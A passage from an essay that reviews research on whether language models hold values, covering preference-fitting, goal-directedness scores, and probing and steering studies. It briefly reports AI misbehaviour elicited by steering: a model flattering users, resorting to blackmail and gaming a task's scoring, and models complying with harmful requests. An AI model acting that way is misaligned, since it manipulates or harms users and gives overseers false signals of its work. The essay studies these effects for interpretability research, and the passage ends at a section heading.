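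The order of the options sometimes mattered. Given a choice between $3,000 and a car, GPT-4o picked whichever was listed as option A. It preferred $10,000 to the car and the car to $1,000 in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues infer that models answer this way to express indifference. They count such pairs as 50–50, which makes the utilities fit better.

But the model could also give these answers by adding a fixed bonus to option A and picking whichever total is higher. The bonus would decide only close cases, and averaging over both orders would remove it. In that case, GPT-4o could slightly prefer the car to $3,000, and counting the pair as 50–50 would hide this preference.

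Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, retested the result about countries by asking GPT-4o to compare lives from 11 countries. On a four-point scale, which forced it to favour one side, GPT-4o favoured some countries over others. On a five-point scale with a neutral option, it answered "No preference" for every pair. The study averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so it tests whether GPT-4o values lives unequally, not whether the ratio is ten to one.

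Khan and colleagues conclude that such preferences are largely created by how the question is asked. Yet the forced answers were not arbitrary. Each pair was presented in both orders, so a habit of favouring the first option would have cancelled out, and something about the countries must have affected the answers. GPT-4o may have a slight leaning that matters only when it cannot stay neutral. Or its training may have taught it to say that all lives are equal without removing a stronger leaning. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model may deny such preferences if asked outright. Answers in these two formats do not show which explanation is right.

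In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices in five contexts: while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, and with no writing task. In one experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six traits, such as having "better vibes" or a higher life expectancy. The researchers then made 300 comparisons, one for each pair of contexts for every model and trait. The context significantly changed the choices in 37 per cent of these comparisons, whereas chance alone would produce about 5 per cent.

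In another experiment they fitted utilities to choices between 50 outcomes. Broad categories of outcome kept roughly the same order in every context, but the median shift in exchange rates was a factor of 2.47. If the utility curves are logarithmic with equal values of a, changing the gap in b by only 0.9a produces a shift that large. The broad order is therefore much better evidence about a model than any particular exchange rate.

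Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such preferences depend on context and are not fixed properties of a model. This is right for the preferences they measured, but a more general goal could still be stable. For example, a model that always aimed to suit the genre would choose differently for a Reddit post and a school essay.

A utility function should also apply to new outcomes. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from Mazeika and colleagues' set and wrote six variants of each, three with less of whatever made the outcome worth choosing and three with more. They compared all seven versions with 30 other outcomes. If a model's values are coherent, it should choose a better version over each of those 30 outcomes at least as often as it chooses a worse version.

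| Model | Curves that never fell, without reasoning | Curves that never fell, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

Coherence did not simply increase with size, since Mini did better than the full model in both conditions. The test is strict in that a single extra loss in 20 trials can make a curve fail, but lenient in that a curve also passes if all seven versions win equally often. Still, the failures show that a utility function can predict a model's choices within a fixed set even when the model chooses inconsistently among slightly different outcomes.

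One response is to fit more than one scale to the choices. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) argues for this, using choices made as researchers varied the prompt's wording, the order of the options and whether the model had to play a role. Program C is a simple system with two lists of scores, but a program with one list and a rule that adjusts the scores to the wording could make the same choices as one with several lists. The number of scales that best fits the choices therefore does not measure how many internal states a system has.

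### Scoring a mouse

A utility scale describes which outcomes a system favours. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a system acts as if it were pursuing a given outcome at all. Following Dennett, the paper scores how much better the system's behaviour can be predicted by supposing that it is optimising a certain utility function than by a uniform guess.

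In their example, cheese is either to a mouse's left or to its right, each with probability one half. The mouse sees where the cheese is and moves left or right. The utility is 1 if the mouse gets the cheese and −1 if it misses.

To avoid assuming that only perfect agents have goals, MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of success the mouse could reach. For each level, they take the most random way of behaving that reaches it, which adds no further assumptions. In this case, the predicted probability of moving towards the cheese is:

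q = e^β / (e^β + e^(−β))

The number β measures how strongly the utility function guides the choice. At β = 0 the prediction is 50 per cent, and it approaches 100 per cent as β grows. For each move, the researchers take the natural logarithm of the probability the hypothesis gave it and subtract ln ½, the logarithm for a uniform guess. The score is the average of these differences, with β chosen to maximise it.

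For a mouse that moves towards the cheese 90 per cent of the time, the best value is β = ln 3, which makes q equal to 0.9. The score is then:

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 − 0.16 = 0.37

The score is in nats, units of information based on natural logarithms. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores ln 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves.

| Share of moves towards the cheese | Score in nats |
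|---|---|
| 100% | 0.69 |
| 90% | 0.37 |
| 80% | 0.19 |
| 50% | 0 |
| 10% | 0.37 |
| 0% | 0.69 |

A mouse that always avoids the cheese scores as high as one that always takes it, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

The score depends only on the choices, the situation and the utility function. Programs A, B and C always choose the higher-ranked task, so all three score the maximum of 0.69 nats per choice for any utility function that ranks the tasks in the order w, x, y, z.

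If the utility function can be about a system's own actions, every system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score, because one can define a utility function that rewards exactly what the system does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that scoring a language model on the text it produces would not be very informative. The utility function has to be about something the text causes, such as whether a program runs or a user changes their mind.

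They also tested the measure in a simulated grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. As they enlarged the goal area from one square to four, the score for reaching it fell, because a larger area is easier to reach and so reaching it is weaker evidence of aiming at it. But when they searched by computer for the utility function that best predicted the same behaviour, the score stayed high. The best route led to the nearest goal squares, so the system looked as if it were aiming at those squares alone.

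### Unwilling or unable

A low score could mean that a system does not care about an outcome or that it is bad at achieving it. Some definitions of goal-directed behaviour combine caring about an outcome with being able to achieve it. For example, Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, define it as the ability to form, understand and achieve objectives.

In *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, Everitt, Garbacea and colleagues (2025) separate willingness from capability. According to Rajcic and Søgaard, the team first estimates a model's relevant capabilities in controlled tests, then calculates the best the model could do with them and compares this with what it does.

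Two mice illustrate why this helps. One misjudges where the cheese is 20 per cent of the time, but always follows its nose. The other always smells the cheese correctly, but moves towards it only 80 per cent of the time. Both get the cheese equally often. If a researcher assumes that both mice know where the cheese is, both score 0.19. If a separate test reveals the first mouse's poor nose, the researcher can calculate how a mouse with that nose would move to maximise its chances of getting the cheese. The first mouse's moves match this prediction perfectly, so it scores 0.69, while the other still scores 0.19.

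The method works only if the system uses its capabilities in the controlled tests. A mouse that did not try to follow a scent in those tests would appear to have a poor sense of smell. The researcher would then underestimate its ability and overestimate how hard it tried later.

### Is goal-directedness objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, partly because of problems with what can count as a goal. They point out that in a grid without cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting cheese as any other. They conclude that, without a qualification, every agent counts as directed towards anything it cannot affect. MacDermott and colleagues' formula gives every such agent a score of zero. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this but reply that zero is also the highest possible score in that grid.

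This is not a problem, because the score measures evidence rather than a percentage of the maximum, and a grid without cheese provides no evidence about whether a mouse wants cheese. MacDermott and colleagues warn that a lack of evidence does not show that a goal is absent. A researcher could test for the goal by adding cheese to the grid.

Rajcic and Søgaard then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. If the utility function depends only on whether the mouse ends up in the hole, both moves have the same utility, so each has a predicted probability of 50 per cent at every value of β, and the score is zero. If it also depends on the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69. So Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the score depends on how one models the situation.

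But a measurement can be relative and still objective. A passenger's speed is zero relative to the train and 100 kilometres an hour relative to the track, and people who use the same frame of reference should get the same number. Likewise, researchers who choose the same situation and utility function should give the same mouse the same score. The black hole shows only that there is no single amount of goal-directedness independent of those choices.

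Their objection about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese might want that piece, any cheese, only its protein, or relief from hunger. More experiments can rule out some of these. If the mouse ignores a different piece of cheese, it did not want just any cheese. But researchers can test only the distinctions they think of, and some descriptions may imply the same choices in every situation. What would satisfy the mouse may also be indeterminate. Rajcic and Søgaard ask whether an agent with the goal of obtaining cheese has succeeded once it has legal rights to the cheese. That indeterminacy lies in the description of the goal, and a more precise description would remove it.

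A further objection concerns several agents, such as two mice that look for the same cheese and can observe each other. If they compete, one may walk away from the cheese to mislead the other, so each has to reason about the other's reasoning. Rajcic and Søgaard argue that the causal diagram then contains a cycle and that the calculation becomes intractable. One can remove the cycle by giving each move a time, so that a mouse's second move depends on its rival's first, but the calculation may still be far too long to carry out. That makes goal-directedness hard to measure, but it can still be an objective fact, just as there is a fact about the best first move in chess even though it is too hard to calculate.

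Rajcic and Søgaard also criticise attempts to find goals inside a system. In *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, Xu and Rivera (2024) trained classifiers on the activations of models that had been trained with either sparse or dense feedback. Sparse feedback comes only at a few points, such as when the model reaches its goal, and Xu and Rivera took it to correspond to goal-directedness. Rajcic and Søgaard object that without exact criteria for having a goal, nobody can check whether such a classifier is reliable on new systems. The classifier may also fail because different systems can implement the same goal differently, or because a goal depends partly on the environment.

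To support this, Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and trained classifiers to predict from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. Rajcic and Søgaard infer that the weights do not directly encode goals.

This does not follow. Very different weights can produce similar behaviour. For example, a network that multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3 gives the same output as one that multiplies by 6 and then by 1. A classifier may fail to learn such equivalences even though the weights completely determine what each network does, and someone could identify the task by running the network on examples. The experiment also used weights, whereas Xu and Rivera used activations, so it does not show that their classifiers fail.

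Rajcic and Søgaard also argue from Dennett's theory that if predictive success is what justifies attributing a goal, attributions that predict equally well are equally justified. They conclude that a score describes the fit between a system and a way of modelling it, not an underlying property of the system. That is true of MacDermott and colleagues' score, which is defined as a measure of fit. But it doesn't follow that goals themselves are never objective unless predictive success is all there is to having a goal, which representationalists deny.

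### Rewards and planners

A proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's Razor Is Insufficient to Infer the Preferences of Irrational Agents*, makes the difficulty more precise. They separate an agent's reward function R, which represents what it wants, from its planner p, the rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. A pair fits the observed behaviour π if p(R) = π. Many different pairs fit any given behaviour. For a mouse that always goes to the cheese, these include:

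| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Cheese is good | Do whatever brings the most reward |
| Cheese is bad | Do whatever brings the least reward |
| Nothing matters | Go to the cheese, whatever the reward |

Counting the possibilities shows how little the behaviour reveals. If the mouse always does the same thing when the cheese is in the same place, it can behave in four ways: go towards the cheese, go away from it, always go left or always go right. A planner assigns one of these behaviours to each reward. With only the three rewards in the table, there are therefore 4³ = 64 planners and 3 × 64 = 192 planner-reward pairs.

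Seeing the mouse always go to the cheese rules out three-quarters of the reward-planner pairs. In the 48 that remain, each of the three rewards is paired with 16 planners. The observation is therefore evidence for one reward over another only if some planners are more plausible than others.

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that choosing the simplest pair of reward and planner that fits an agent's behaviour does not reliably identify what the agent wants. Anyone who has such a pair can work out the behaviour from it, so describing the behaviour takes hardly more information than describing the pair. From the behaviour, one can then construct a pair in which every outcome has the same reward and the planner produces that behaviour regardless of the reward. This pair is always almost as simple as the simplest one, whatever the agent really wants.

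Anyone who infers goals from choices has to make assumptions about the planner. The random-utility formula assumes that an outcome with a higher average utility is chosen more often. MacDermott and colleagues also allow planners that favor outcomes with lower utility, which is why a mouse that loves cheese and one that hates it can get the same score. Interpretationists assume that agents are roughly rational, which rules out a mouse that hates cheese but always takes it. This assumption seems reasonable for mice, which evolved to find food. It is less clear what to assume about a language model, because training could have given it habits that serve no goal.

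### What more choices could settle

More data can close some of these gaps. Asking about a new task, v, settles where it belongs in program B's ranking. If a model's honest answers might come from a wish for approval, researchers can test this by offering it approval for a lie. Offering it gambles can show how much more it favours one outcome than another. Even a goal that matches the intended one throughout testing but differs elsewhere would be revealed by the model's choices in a situation where the two goals lead to different choices.

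Even a complete record of the choices a system would make in every possible situation fits many pairs of reward and planner, and it does not distinguish programs A, B and C. An observer with this record can tell whether an attribution is correct if it depends only on behaviour, but not if it requires a single internal state.

Some of the remaining alternatives differ only in notation. A program could store penalties of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for w, x, y and z and choose the task with the lowest penalty. Subtracting each penalty from 5 gives program B's scores, so it makes little difference whether we say this program maximises a score or minimises a penalty. But no relabelling turns program A's six independent stored choices into four scores. Program A is more like the mouse for which nothing matters, because it stores what to choose but no measure of how good each task is.

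## Have states that play the role of a value been found in models?

Four studies from 2026 looked inside language models for evidence that choices alone cannot provide, and reported internal states that correlate with what a model favours. To judge whether any of these states plays the role of a value, one first has to say what a state in that role would do.

### Three tests for an occupant

Gilg and colleagues list three properties of an evaluative representation, and each can serve as a test for an occupant.

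| Test | Part of the role it covers | What a pass leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction: readings of the state predict choices across tasks and contexts | Input clauses, since the state has to occur in the right situations | Whether the model uses the state |
| Change: the reading for an option changes when the model's evaluation of that option changes | Input clauses, since the state has to depend on more than what the option is | Whether the state follows the evaluation or something that changes along with it |
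| Alteration: altering the state changes the choice | Output clauses | Whether the state affects choices when nobody alters it |

Program C shows how a state can pass one test and fail another. Its list of scores for questions contains the same numbers as its list for commands, so you can predict C's response to a command by reading the question list. But editing the question list doesn't change how C responds to commands.

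None of the three tests covers the internal-role clauses. Testing those clauses requires cases where two considerations conflict, such as telling the truth and pleasing the user. The tests also do not show that a state is the only one that plays the role. To show that, researchers would have to remove the state and see whether the preference disappears.

### Choices between tasks

Gilg and colleagues trained their probes on 4,000 of their 6,000 tasks, used 1,000 to adjust the training and kept 1,000 for testing. The probes' estimates correlated at 0.87 with the scores fitted to Gemma-3-27B's choices, and at 0.94 with the scores fitted to those of a larger model, Qwen-3.5-122B. When they left a whole topic, such as mathematics or fiction, out of the training and tested the probes on it, the correlations were still 0.83 and 0.87.

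A probe could do this well just by detecting what a task is about. If a model avoids harmful requests and likes writing stories, a probe that detects harm and stories will predict many of its choices. So the researchers trained another probe to predict the same scores from the output of a text encoder, a separate model that turns a text into numbers summarising its content. This baseline did worse than the probes on the models' own activations, and the gap grew when they left out a topic. The activations therefore contain information about preferences that is harder to get from the text. But this information need not be about value, because the activations may just represent a task in more useful detail than the encoder does.

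The test of change deals with this better because it keeps the task the same and varies the preference. Gilg and colleagues took 500 harmful tasks and had a language model rewrite each as a harmless task on the same topic. They supplied replies that carried out the tasks and read the probe at the end of each reply. The table shows the probe's average estimate for the harmful tasks minus its average estimate for the harmless ones.

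| Source of the estimate | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil persona, the estimate from Gemma's activations was higher for the harmful tasks than for the others, while the estimate from the encoder was still lower for the harmful tasks. The encoder processed the same conversations, so their content does not easily explain why the difference reversed in Gemma's activations. A prompt for a different character that does not reverse the assistant's preferences made the difference smaller but did not reverse it.

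The sign changed only in Gemma, and only at the end of the reply. At the end of the user's message, and in Qwen at both points, the difference moved towards zero without crossing it. In a similar test with true and false statements, the encoder's estimates changed sign when the model was prompted to lie, so a change of sign does not prove that a state is evaluative.

Smaller changes gave more consistent results. When the researchers added a sentence such as "You adore cheese", the change in the probe's estimates for tasks about cheese correlated at about 0.95 with the change in the model's choices. The correlation was 0.88 when the prompt combined a liking with a dislike and the task involved both, such as a maths problem about cheese for a model told that it loves maths and dislikes cheese. This second result is some evidence about an internal-role clause, because the prompt does not say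 how to weigh the two preferences.

Gilg and colleagues tested alteration by steering Gemma on 150 pairs of tasks, with each pair presented in both orders. Gemma chose a task about 1 per cent of the time when steered most strongly against it, and about 99 per cent of the time when steered most strongly towards it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. The researchers chose this range of strengths after seeing the results, so the exact endpoints are exploratory, but that can hardly explain so large an effect.

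The direction came from the default assistant's choices, but steering along it also controlled the choices of six prompted personas. It predicted those choices much less well. The probe's estimates had a positive correlation of 0.243 with the evil persona's scores, even though the assistant's own scores correlate negatively with them, but this correlation accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation.

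### Adding a direction and taking it away

The probe predicted choices better in Qwen than in Gemma, but steering hardly worked. Steering from one extreme to the other changed the rate of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 in Gemma, and much stronger steering did not help. Qwen may not use the information that the probe reads, or it may use that information in a way that this kind of steering cannot affect, since Qwen sends different pieces of text through different parts of its network. The experiment used only ten pairs of tasks, too few to decide between these explanations.

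Gilg and colleagues also removed the direction from Gemma's activations while the model ran. Gemma made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Removing a random direction changed more of its choices, leaving 75 to 97 per cent the same. This is puzzling, because a random direction should matter less than one that correlates with preference. The researchers' simplest explanation is that Gemma's choices also depend on many other directions. They acknowledge that removing one direction out of 5,376 may not be enough.

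Adding something to a state can thus change a choice even if the choice does not depend on that state alone. Suppose a program stores five copies of program B's scores and adds them up, giving w a total of 20 and z a total of 5. Adding 20 to z's score in one copy raises z's total to 25, which beats every other task. Deleting that copy instead leaves totals of 16, 12, 8 and 4, so the order of the tasks does not change.

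Other directions in Gemma also carry information about preferences. Gilg and colleagues removed the original direction from the recorded activations and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe predicted choices almost as well as the original on topics included in its training, but failed on topics left out. So the original direction is more general than the others, although Gilg and colleagues claim only that it exists, not that it is unique.

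They also found signs that Gemma's choice forms in steps. Steering works best in layers 17 to 26, at the words that describe the tasks. Later, mainly in layers 28 to 34, the marker that ends the user's message seems to hold the choice. When the researchers replaced the activations at this marker with those from a run that listed the same tasks in the opposite order, the choice flipped in 57 per cent of cases. Steering acts at an earlier stage than the stored choice, which suggests that the direction is not just a record of a decision the model has already made.

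In Gemma, the direction partly plays the role of favouring a task. It passes all three tests to some degree, but the preference remains when the direction is removed, so it is not the only state behind the choices. In Qwen, the evidence shows only that a state correlates with preferences, not that it affects them.

### Value, confidence or approval

The word "value" has a technical meaning in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it. The value of a situation is the reward the system can expect from that point on. In *The Value Axis*, Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026) looked in the small language model Qwen3-8B for something similar, a direction that represents how likely the model's current approach is to succeed.

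They used 300 artificial conversations in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden criterion, such as including a dash, and learns only whether each attempt succeeded. From each conversation, they took the first paragraph written after the player had discovered the criterion and subtracted the average activations before the dash from the average after it. They then averaged these differences over the conversations to get the direction.

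Jiang and colleagues found that activation along the direction is correlated with confidence in other settings. On competition maths problems, it fell just before the model wrote something like "Wait" and changed its approach. Steering towards high values made the model change its approach less often and made it more likely to say that its answer was correct. When they asked whether the answer was incorrect, steering made the model less likely to say yes, so it did not simply make the model agree.

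They then trained 50 copies of the model to choose a particular word, such as "grapefruit", from a short list. This raised how often the models chose the word from 27 to 88 per cent. To see whether the direction reflected the new preference, they put each word on the list into the model's reply and compared the activations. The preferred word had the highest reading in 21 per cent of trials before training, close to chance, and in 36.2 per cent afterwards. Training therefore changed the reading, but in most trials another word still had the highest one.

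The reading barely changed when the word appeared in the user's message instead of the reply. Jiang and colleagues also steered the original model at the preferred word in the user's list. If the direction represented how desirable an option is, raising it there should have made the model choose the word more often. Instead, the model chose the word about 38 per cent of the time with almost no steering, and less often when they steered strongly either way.

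This supports Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that the direction tracks the model's confidence in what it is doing. The direction correlates with the trained preference, and manipulating it changes the model's confidence, but it does not play the role of favouring a word. It may still play a different role, that of expecting to succeed.

Another direction did slightly better. Jiang and colleagues obtained it by comparing the paragraph in which the player discovered the criterion with the next one, written after positive feedback. Steering along it at the preferred word raised the rate of choosing that word from 37.7 to 44.1 per cent. They suggest that this direction represents how good something is, meaning how likely it is to earn the user's approval.

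Gemma's preference direction might also represent expected approval. Developers train assistants to give replies that people approve of, so the tasks an assistant favours are largely the ones that would earn approval. Gilg and colleagues consider the related possibility that steering only makes a model obey its persona prompt more closely. They reply that steering can make the evil persona choose harmless tasks, which its prompt tells it to avoid. This is good evidence against the obedience explanation, but it doesn't rule out expected approval, because raising the approval that the model expects for a harmless task would also make the persona choose it. To separate approval from preference, researchers would need to test cases where the two conflict, such as when a user praises a task that the model normally avoids.

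### Giving a model a preference

Berg and Kaiser (2026), in *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, tried to create a preference rather than look for an existing one. In each of seven openly available models, they found a valence direction by comparing activations for short passages about positive states, such as contentment and relief, with activations for passages about negative states, such as distress and dread.

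In each session, the model visits two zones with meaningless labels, such as Zone K7 and Zone M2, six times each and describes every visit. It then chooses which zone to continue in. Steering the model during its visits to K7 would make its descriptions more cheerful or gloomier, and the model might then choose a zone based on those words. Berg and Kaiser observed this effect and designed an experiment to exclude it.

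In that experiment, the model wrote all its descriptions without steering. Berg and Kaiser then ran the finished text through the model again and steered only while it processed the visits to one zone. As a model processes text, it stores the results of its calculations in a cache and consults them when it continues. The words were therefore the same with and without steering, but the cache was different. Steering was off when the model made its choice. They measured its preference as:

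m = ln(p₁ / p₂)

Here p₁ is the probability of choosing the zone with steering and p₂ is the probability of choosing the other zone. If the two are equal, m is 0. If steering raises p₁ to 0.73 and lowers p₂ to 0.27, m rises to about 1.

In OLMo-2-32B, m rose steadily as the steering became more positive. Random directions of the same size had effects close to zero, and directions for large and small, fast and slow, and indoor and outdoor had smaller effects than the valence direction. The effect of valence steering reversed when the researchers asked the model which zone it would rather avoid, so steering had not just made one zone's name more likely to appear in an answer.

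The effect was robust in five of the seven models, but not in Gemma-3-27B, even though steering along the preference direction controls that model's choices between tasks almost completely. The experiments differ too much for a direct comparison, but they give no reason to think that a single state in Gemma plays the role of a preference for both tasks and zones.

Berg and Kaiser also studied OLMo-2-32B at four stages of training. The effect was small in the base model, which had only learned to predict text. It grew mainly during direct preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of replies to produce the preferred one. The valence direction hardly changed between the stages. Almost the same direction was therefore present before it had much influence on choices, which fits the view that a state has its role only contingently.

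It is less clear that the state is the model's own preference. In another version, Berg and Kaiser steered while the text described visits by a person called Maya. This moved the model's choice about as much as steering during its own visits, with ratios of 1.08, 1.01 and 0.99 in the three models they tested. Steering also changed which zone the model predicted Sam would choose, although Sam had never been to either. They infer that the model mainly represents the zone as good or bad for anyone. On this reading, the state is more like a belief that a place is pleasant than a liking for it.

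In another experiment, OLMo-2-32B had a tool that could switch the steering off. The model used it in about 35 per cent of turns under the strongest negative steering, compared with 7 per cent under random directions and 4 to 5 per cent under positive steering. This looks like avoidance of a negative state, but the model's context also included what it had written while steered, so it might have been responding to gloomy text.

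Altering a state can also give it an influence it does not normally have. Suppose program B added a spare number, normally 0, to each task's score. Changing z's spare number to 10 would make z win every pair, but would not show that the spare numbers had affected any earlier choice. Likewise, Berg and Kaiser show that five models can use a stored valence to choose, but not that their ordinary preferences depend on one. The state partly plays the role of an artificial preference, and is at most a candidate for the role of the values that models have without steering.

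### Emotion concepts

In the remaining study, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model*, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic searched for representations of emotions in Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Gilg and colleagues, Sofroniew's team had the model write stories about 171 emotions and averaged its activations to find a direction for each. Zare's *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) reports that steering along such directions changed the model's preferences and how often it flattered users, resorted to blackmail or gamed the scoring of a task instead of doing it.

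Some of the evidence that these directions represent emotion concepts could be explained by word associations alone. As a safeguard, the story writer was told not to use the name of the emotion or its synonyms. But a story about a desperate man may still mention an arrest, a lost job and a wife who has left, and such words often occur near "desperate" in ordinary text. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) repeats the test with averaged word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that reflect which words tend to occur together. Emotions can be read from these vectors too, even when the text is on a new topic and doesn't name the emotion. Since word associations are enough to pass this test, passing it does not show that a model represents emotions in any richer way.

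This criticism applies to the test of prediction, but it doesn't explain why steering changes how often a model blackmails someone. A list of word associations could not cause that change by itself. Zare therefore finds strong evidence that the model uses these representations, but only partial evidence that they are coherent, and no proof that the same method of reading them works across subjects.

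Even strong evidence that a model uses a representation leaves its role in the model unclear. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (2026) objects that emotion representations change a model's output but do not reorganise its attention, speed of decision and motivation the way emotions do in animals. Evidence about values has a further gap, because a state can affect how someone acts on a value without being that value. A nervous person, for example, may lie more often than a calm person who values honesty equally. Similarly, a direction that changes how often a model flatters users might affect its honesty without being what makes it favour honesty. The emotion directions therefore correlate with value-related behaviour and let researchers change it, but they have not been shown to play the role of values.

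### Are internal methods too fragile?

The philosophers Daniel Friedman and Eamon Duede think this approach risks starting at the wrong level. In *Interpretability Propositional and Mechanistic Needs Behavior*, they say researchers usually find a candidate state inside a model, check whether it does what a belief, desire or intention typically does, and, if it does, conclude that it is one. They argue that the tools for checking are too coarse to rule out rival explanations.

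Their main example is the difference between believing something and accepting it. A lawyer may accept for the purposes of a trial that her client is innocent, and plan her case accordingly, without believing it. Both states guide action and have to fit with her other assumptions, but acceptance varies with what is at stake, while belief depends on the evidence and stays the same across contexts. A probe that separates sentences the model treats as true from sentences it treats as false does not detect this difference. Detecting it requires changing the stakes and the evidence and observing how the state responds.

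Another problem is that the labels researchers supply may not match what a probe detects. A probe trained on true and false statements might pick up what most experts believe, because either label would sort the training examples the same way. Friedman and Duede also warn against interpreting a state in isolation. When a model has settled on a rhyme for a couplet, a rival word can still influence the line it writes. The model may nonetheless be committed to its rhyme, since people with firm intentions also make backup plans.

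They compare this with an argument about neuroscience by Krakauer and colleagues, who doubted that anyone could discover flight by studying an ostrich feather in isolation. In one of their examples, scientists used signals that covered the whole fish to study how weakly electric fish keep their electric fields from interfering with one another. Scientists later watched the fish catch prey and learned that such signals serve mainly for communication, while prey produce narrower ones. They discovered the mechanism that filters narrow signals only when they applied those signals.

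Friedman and Duede therefore want research to begin with behaviour in many contexts. They treat the conversation as a language model's environment, and propose varying the model's training and standing instructions, its prompts, its tools and how much of the earlier conversation it can use. They accept that work on mechanisms is worth pursuing, but do not accept that it is the largest part of the answer.

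The case also applies to values. A model might favour truthful answers generally, or only treat truthfulness as the policy for the present conversation, and a probe trained in one context could not be used to distinguish the two. Gilg and colleagues' results give this worry some support. When they used further training, not just a prompt, to turn Qwen into a sadist, the direction from the default assistant no longer predicted its preferences (the correlation was −0.10). Testing only prompted personas would have given a misleading picture of how widely the direction applies.

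The best reply is that internal methods do need behavioural evidence, but this doesn't count against them. Gilg and colleagues began with thousands of choices and found the limits of their direction by applying the same probe in new contexts. Varying the context makes both internal methods and behavioural tests more reliable. Behavioural results are fragile too. For example, GPT-4o's apparent preference for lives in some countries disappeared when the scale included a neutral option.

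Observing a model in more contexts also cannot replace an internal experiment, as programs B and C show. In Berg and Kaiser's main result, a model made different choices after exactly the same words, so changing the conversation could not have produced it. Friedman and Duede can answer that people who need to predict or control a model may not care which state produces its behaviour. They explicitly set aside whether models have mental states, which is reasonable for their purposes but leaves open whether a role has an occupant.

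Combining the two approaches would test honesty better than any of the four studies does. Behavioural researchers could design situations in which a false reply would please the user, spare the model effort or go unnoticed, on topics from medicine to tax law and under several personas. Others could then look for a state that becomes active whenever the model considers a reply it believes is false, weaken that state, and measure whether the model lies more often. If it did so in every situation, the state would be a serious candidate for the one that plays the role of valuing honesty. If it did so only when a lie would please the user, the state's role would be narrower than that.

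## Can one value rest on several mechanisms?

A language model may answer honestly without being told to, or because its prompt tells it to value honesty. Someone who reads only the answers may not be able to tell which. If separate mechanisms produce the two kinds of answer, "this model values honesty" could refer to either mechanism, both, or something they share.

### Unprompted and prompted values

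*Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression* compares such mechanisms in small, openly available models. It uses the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of ten basic human values, which includes benevolence, power, achievement and security. The researchers collected 26,334 opening messages people had sent to chatbots and generated replies under two conditions. In the intrinsic condition, they left the system prompt empty (this prompt holds the standing instructions that come before a conversation). In the prompted condition, they used it to tell the model that it valued, for example, stimulation, and to define that word.

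Another language model then sorted the replies in each condition by whether they expressed the value. For each layer, the researchers calculated a value vector:

value vector = average activations in replies that express the value − average activations in replies that do not

Each value therefore has an intrinsic vector and a prompted one. In Qwen2.5-7B, these two vectors point in partly similar directions. Two random directions in a space of 3,584 dimensions would be almost perpendicular, so chance does not explain the overlap. Subject matter might explain some of it, since a reply that expresses achievement probably talks about achievement in both conditions.

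Steering provides better evidence. The researchers steered with each vector, and also with what remained of it after they removed the part that lies along the other vector. Suppose the intrinsic vector is (4, 3) and the prompted vector is (4, −3). Their dot product is 16 − 9 = 7, and the squared length of the prompted vector is 25, so what remains of the intrinsic vector is:

(4, 3) − (7/25) × (4, −3) = (2.88, 3.84)

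The table shows how much steering raised Qwen2.5-7B's scores for the target value, averaged over the ten values and five languages.

| Direction | Questionnaire, 6-point scale | Free-form answers, 10-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intrinsic | +1.74 | +0.98 |
| Prompted | +2.21 | +1.04 |
| Remainder of intrinsic | +0.47 | +0.48 |
| Remainder of prompted | +1.62 | +0.52 |

On the questionnaire, the prompted remainder kept about 73 per cent of the full vector's effect, and the intrinsic remainder kept 27 per cent. The researchers infer that the prompted vector contains extra information. In free-form answers, however, both remainders kept about half, so the size of the difference depends on the test format.

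The remainders also do not isolate what is unique to each mechanism. In the small example, the two vectors share a first number of 4, and 2.88 of that is still in the remainder. Some of a remainder's effect could therefore come from what the mechanisms share.

The researchers examined that shared part separately and found individual neurons whose output, a fixed pattern each one adds to the activations, lies close to the direction the two vectors share. Amplifying these neurons often raised expression of the value more than amplifying neurons specific to one condition. The ten shared directions also roughly reproduced the circle in Schwartz's theory, where compatible values lie close together and conflicting ones lie opposite each other, while the directions that capture the contrast between the two conditions did not. This suggests that the shared part concerns the values themselves.

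The unshared parts have different effects. Steering with the intrinsic vector for achievement produced frequent words such as "work" and "project", while the prompted vector produced "achievement" and "goals". Some neurons specific to the intrinsic condition responded to personal effort and setbacks, even in text that did not name the value.

For each of the ten values, the researchers then subtracted the intrinsic vector from the prompted one. The ten differences pointed in similar directions, and steering along their average made models more obedient in general. The models more often followed instructions about grammatical gender in translations and instructions to comply with harmful requests they would otherwise have refused. Part of the prompted mechanism therefore involves following instructions, whichever value the prompt names.

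### A program with shared and separate scores

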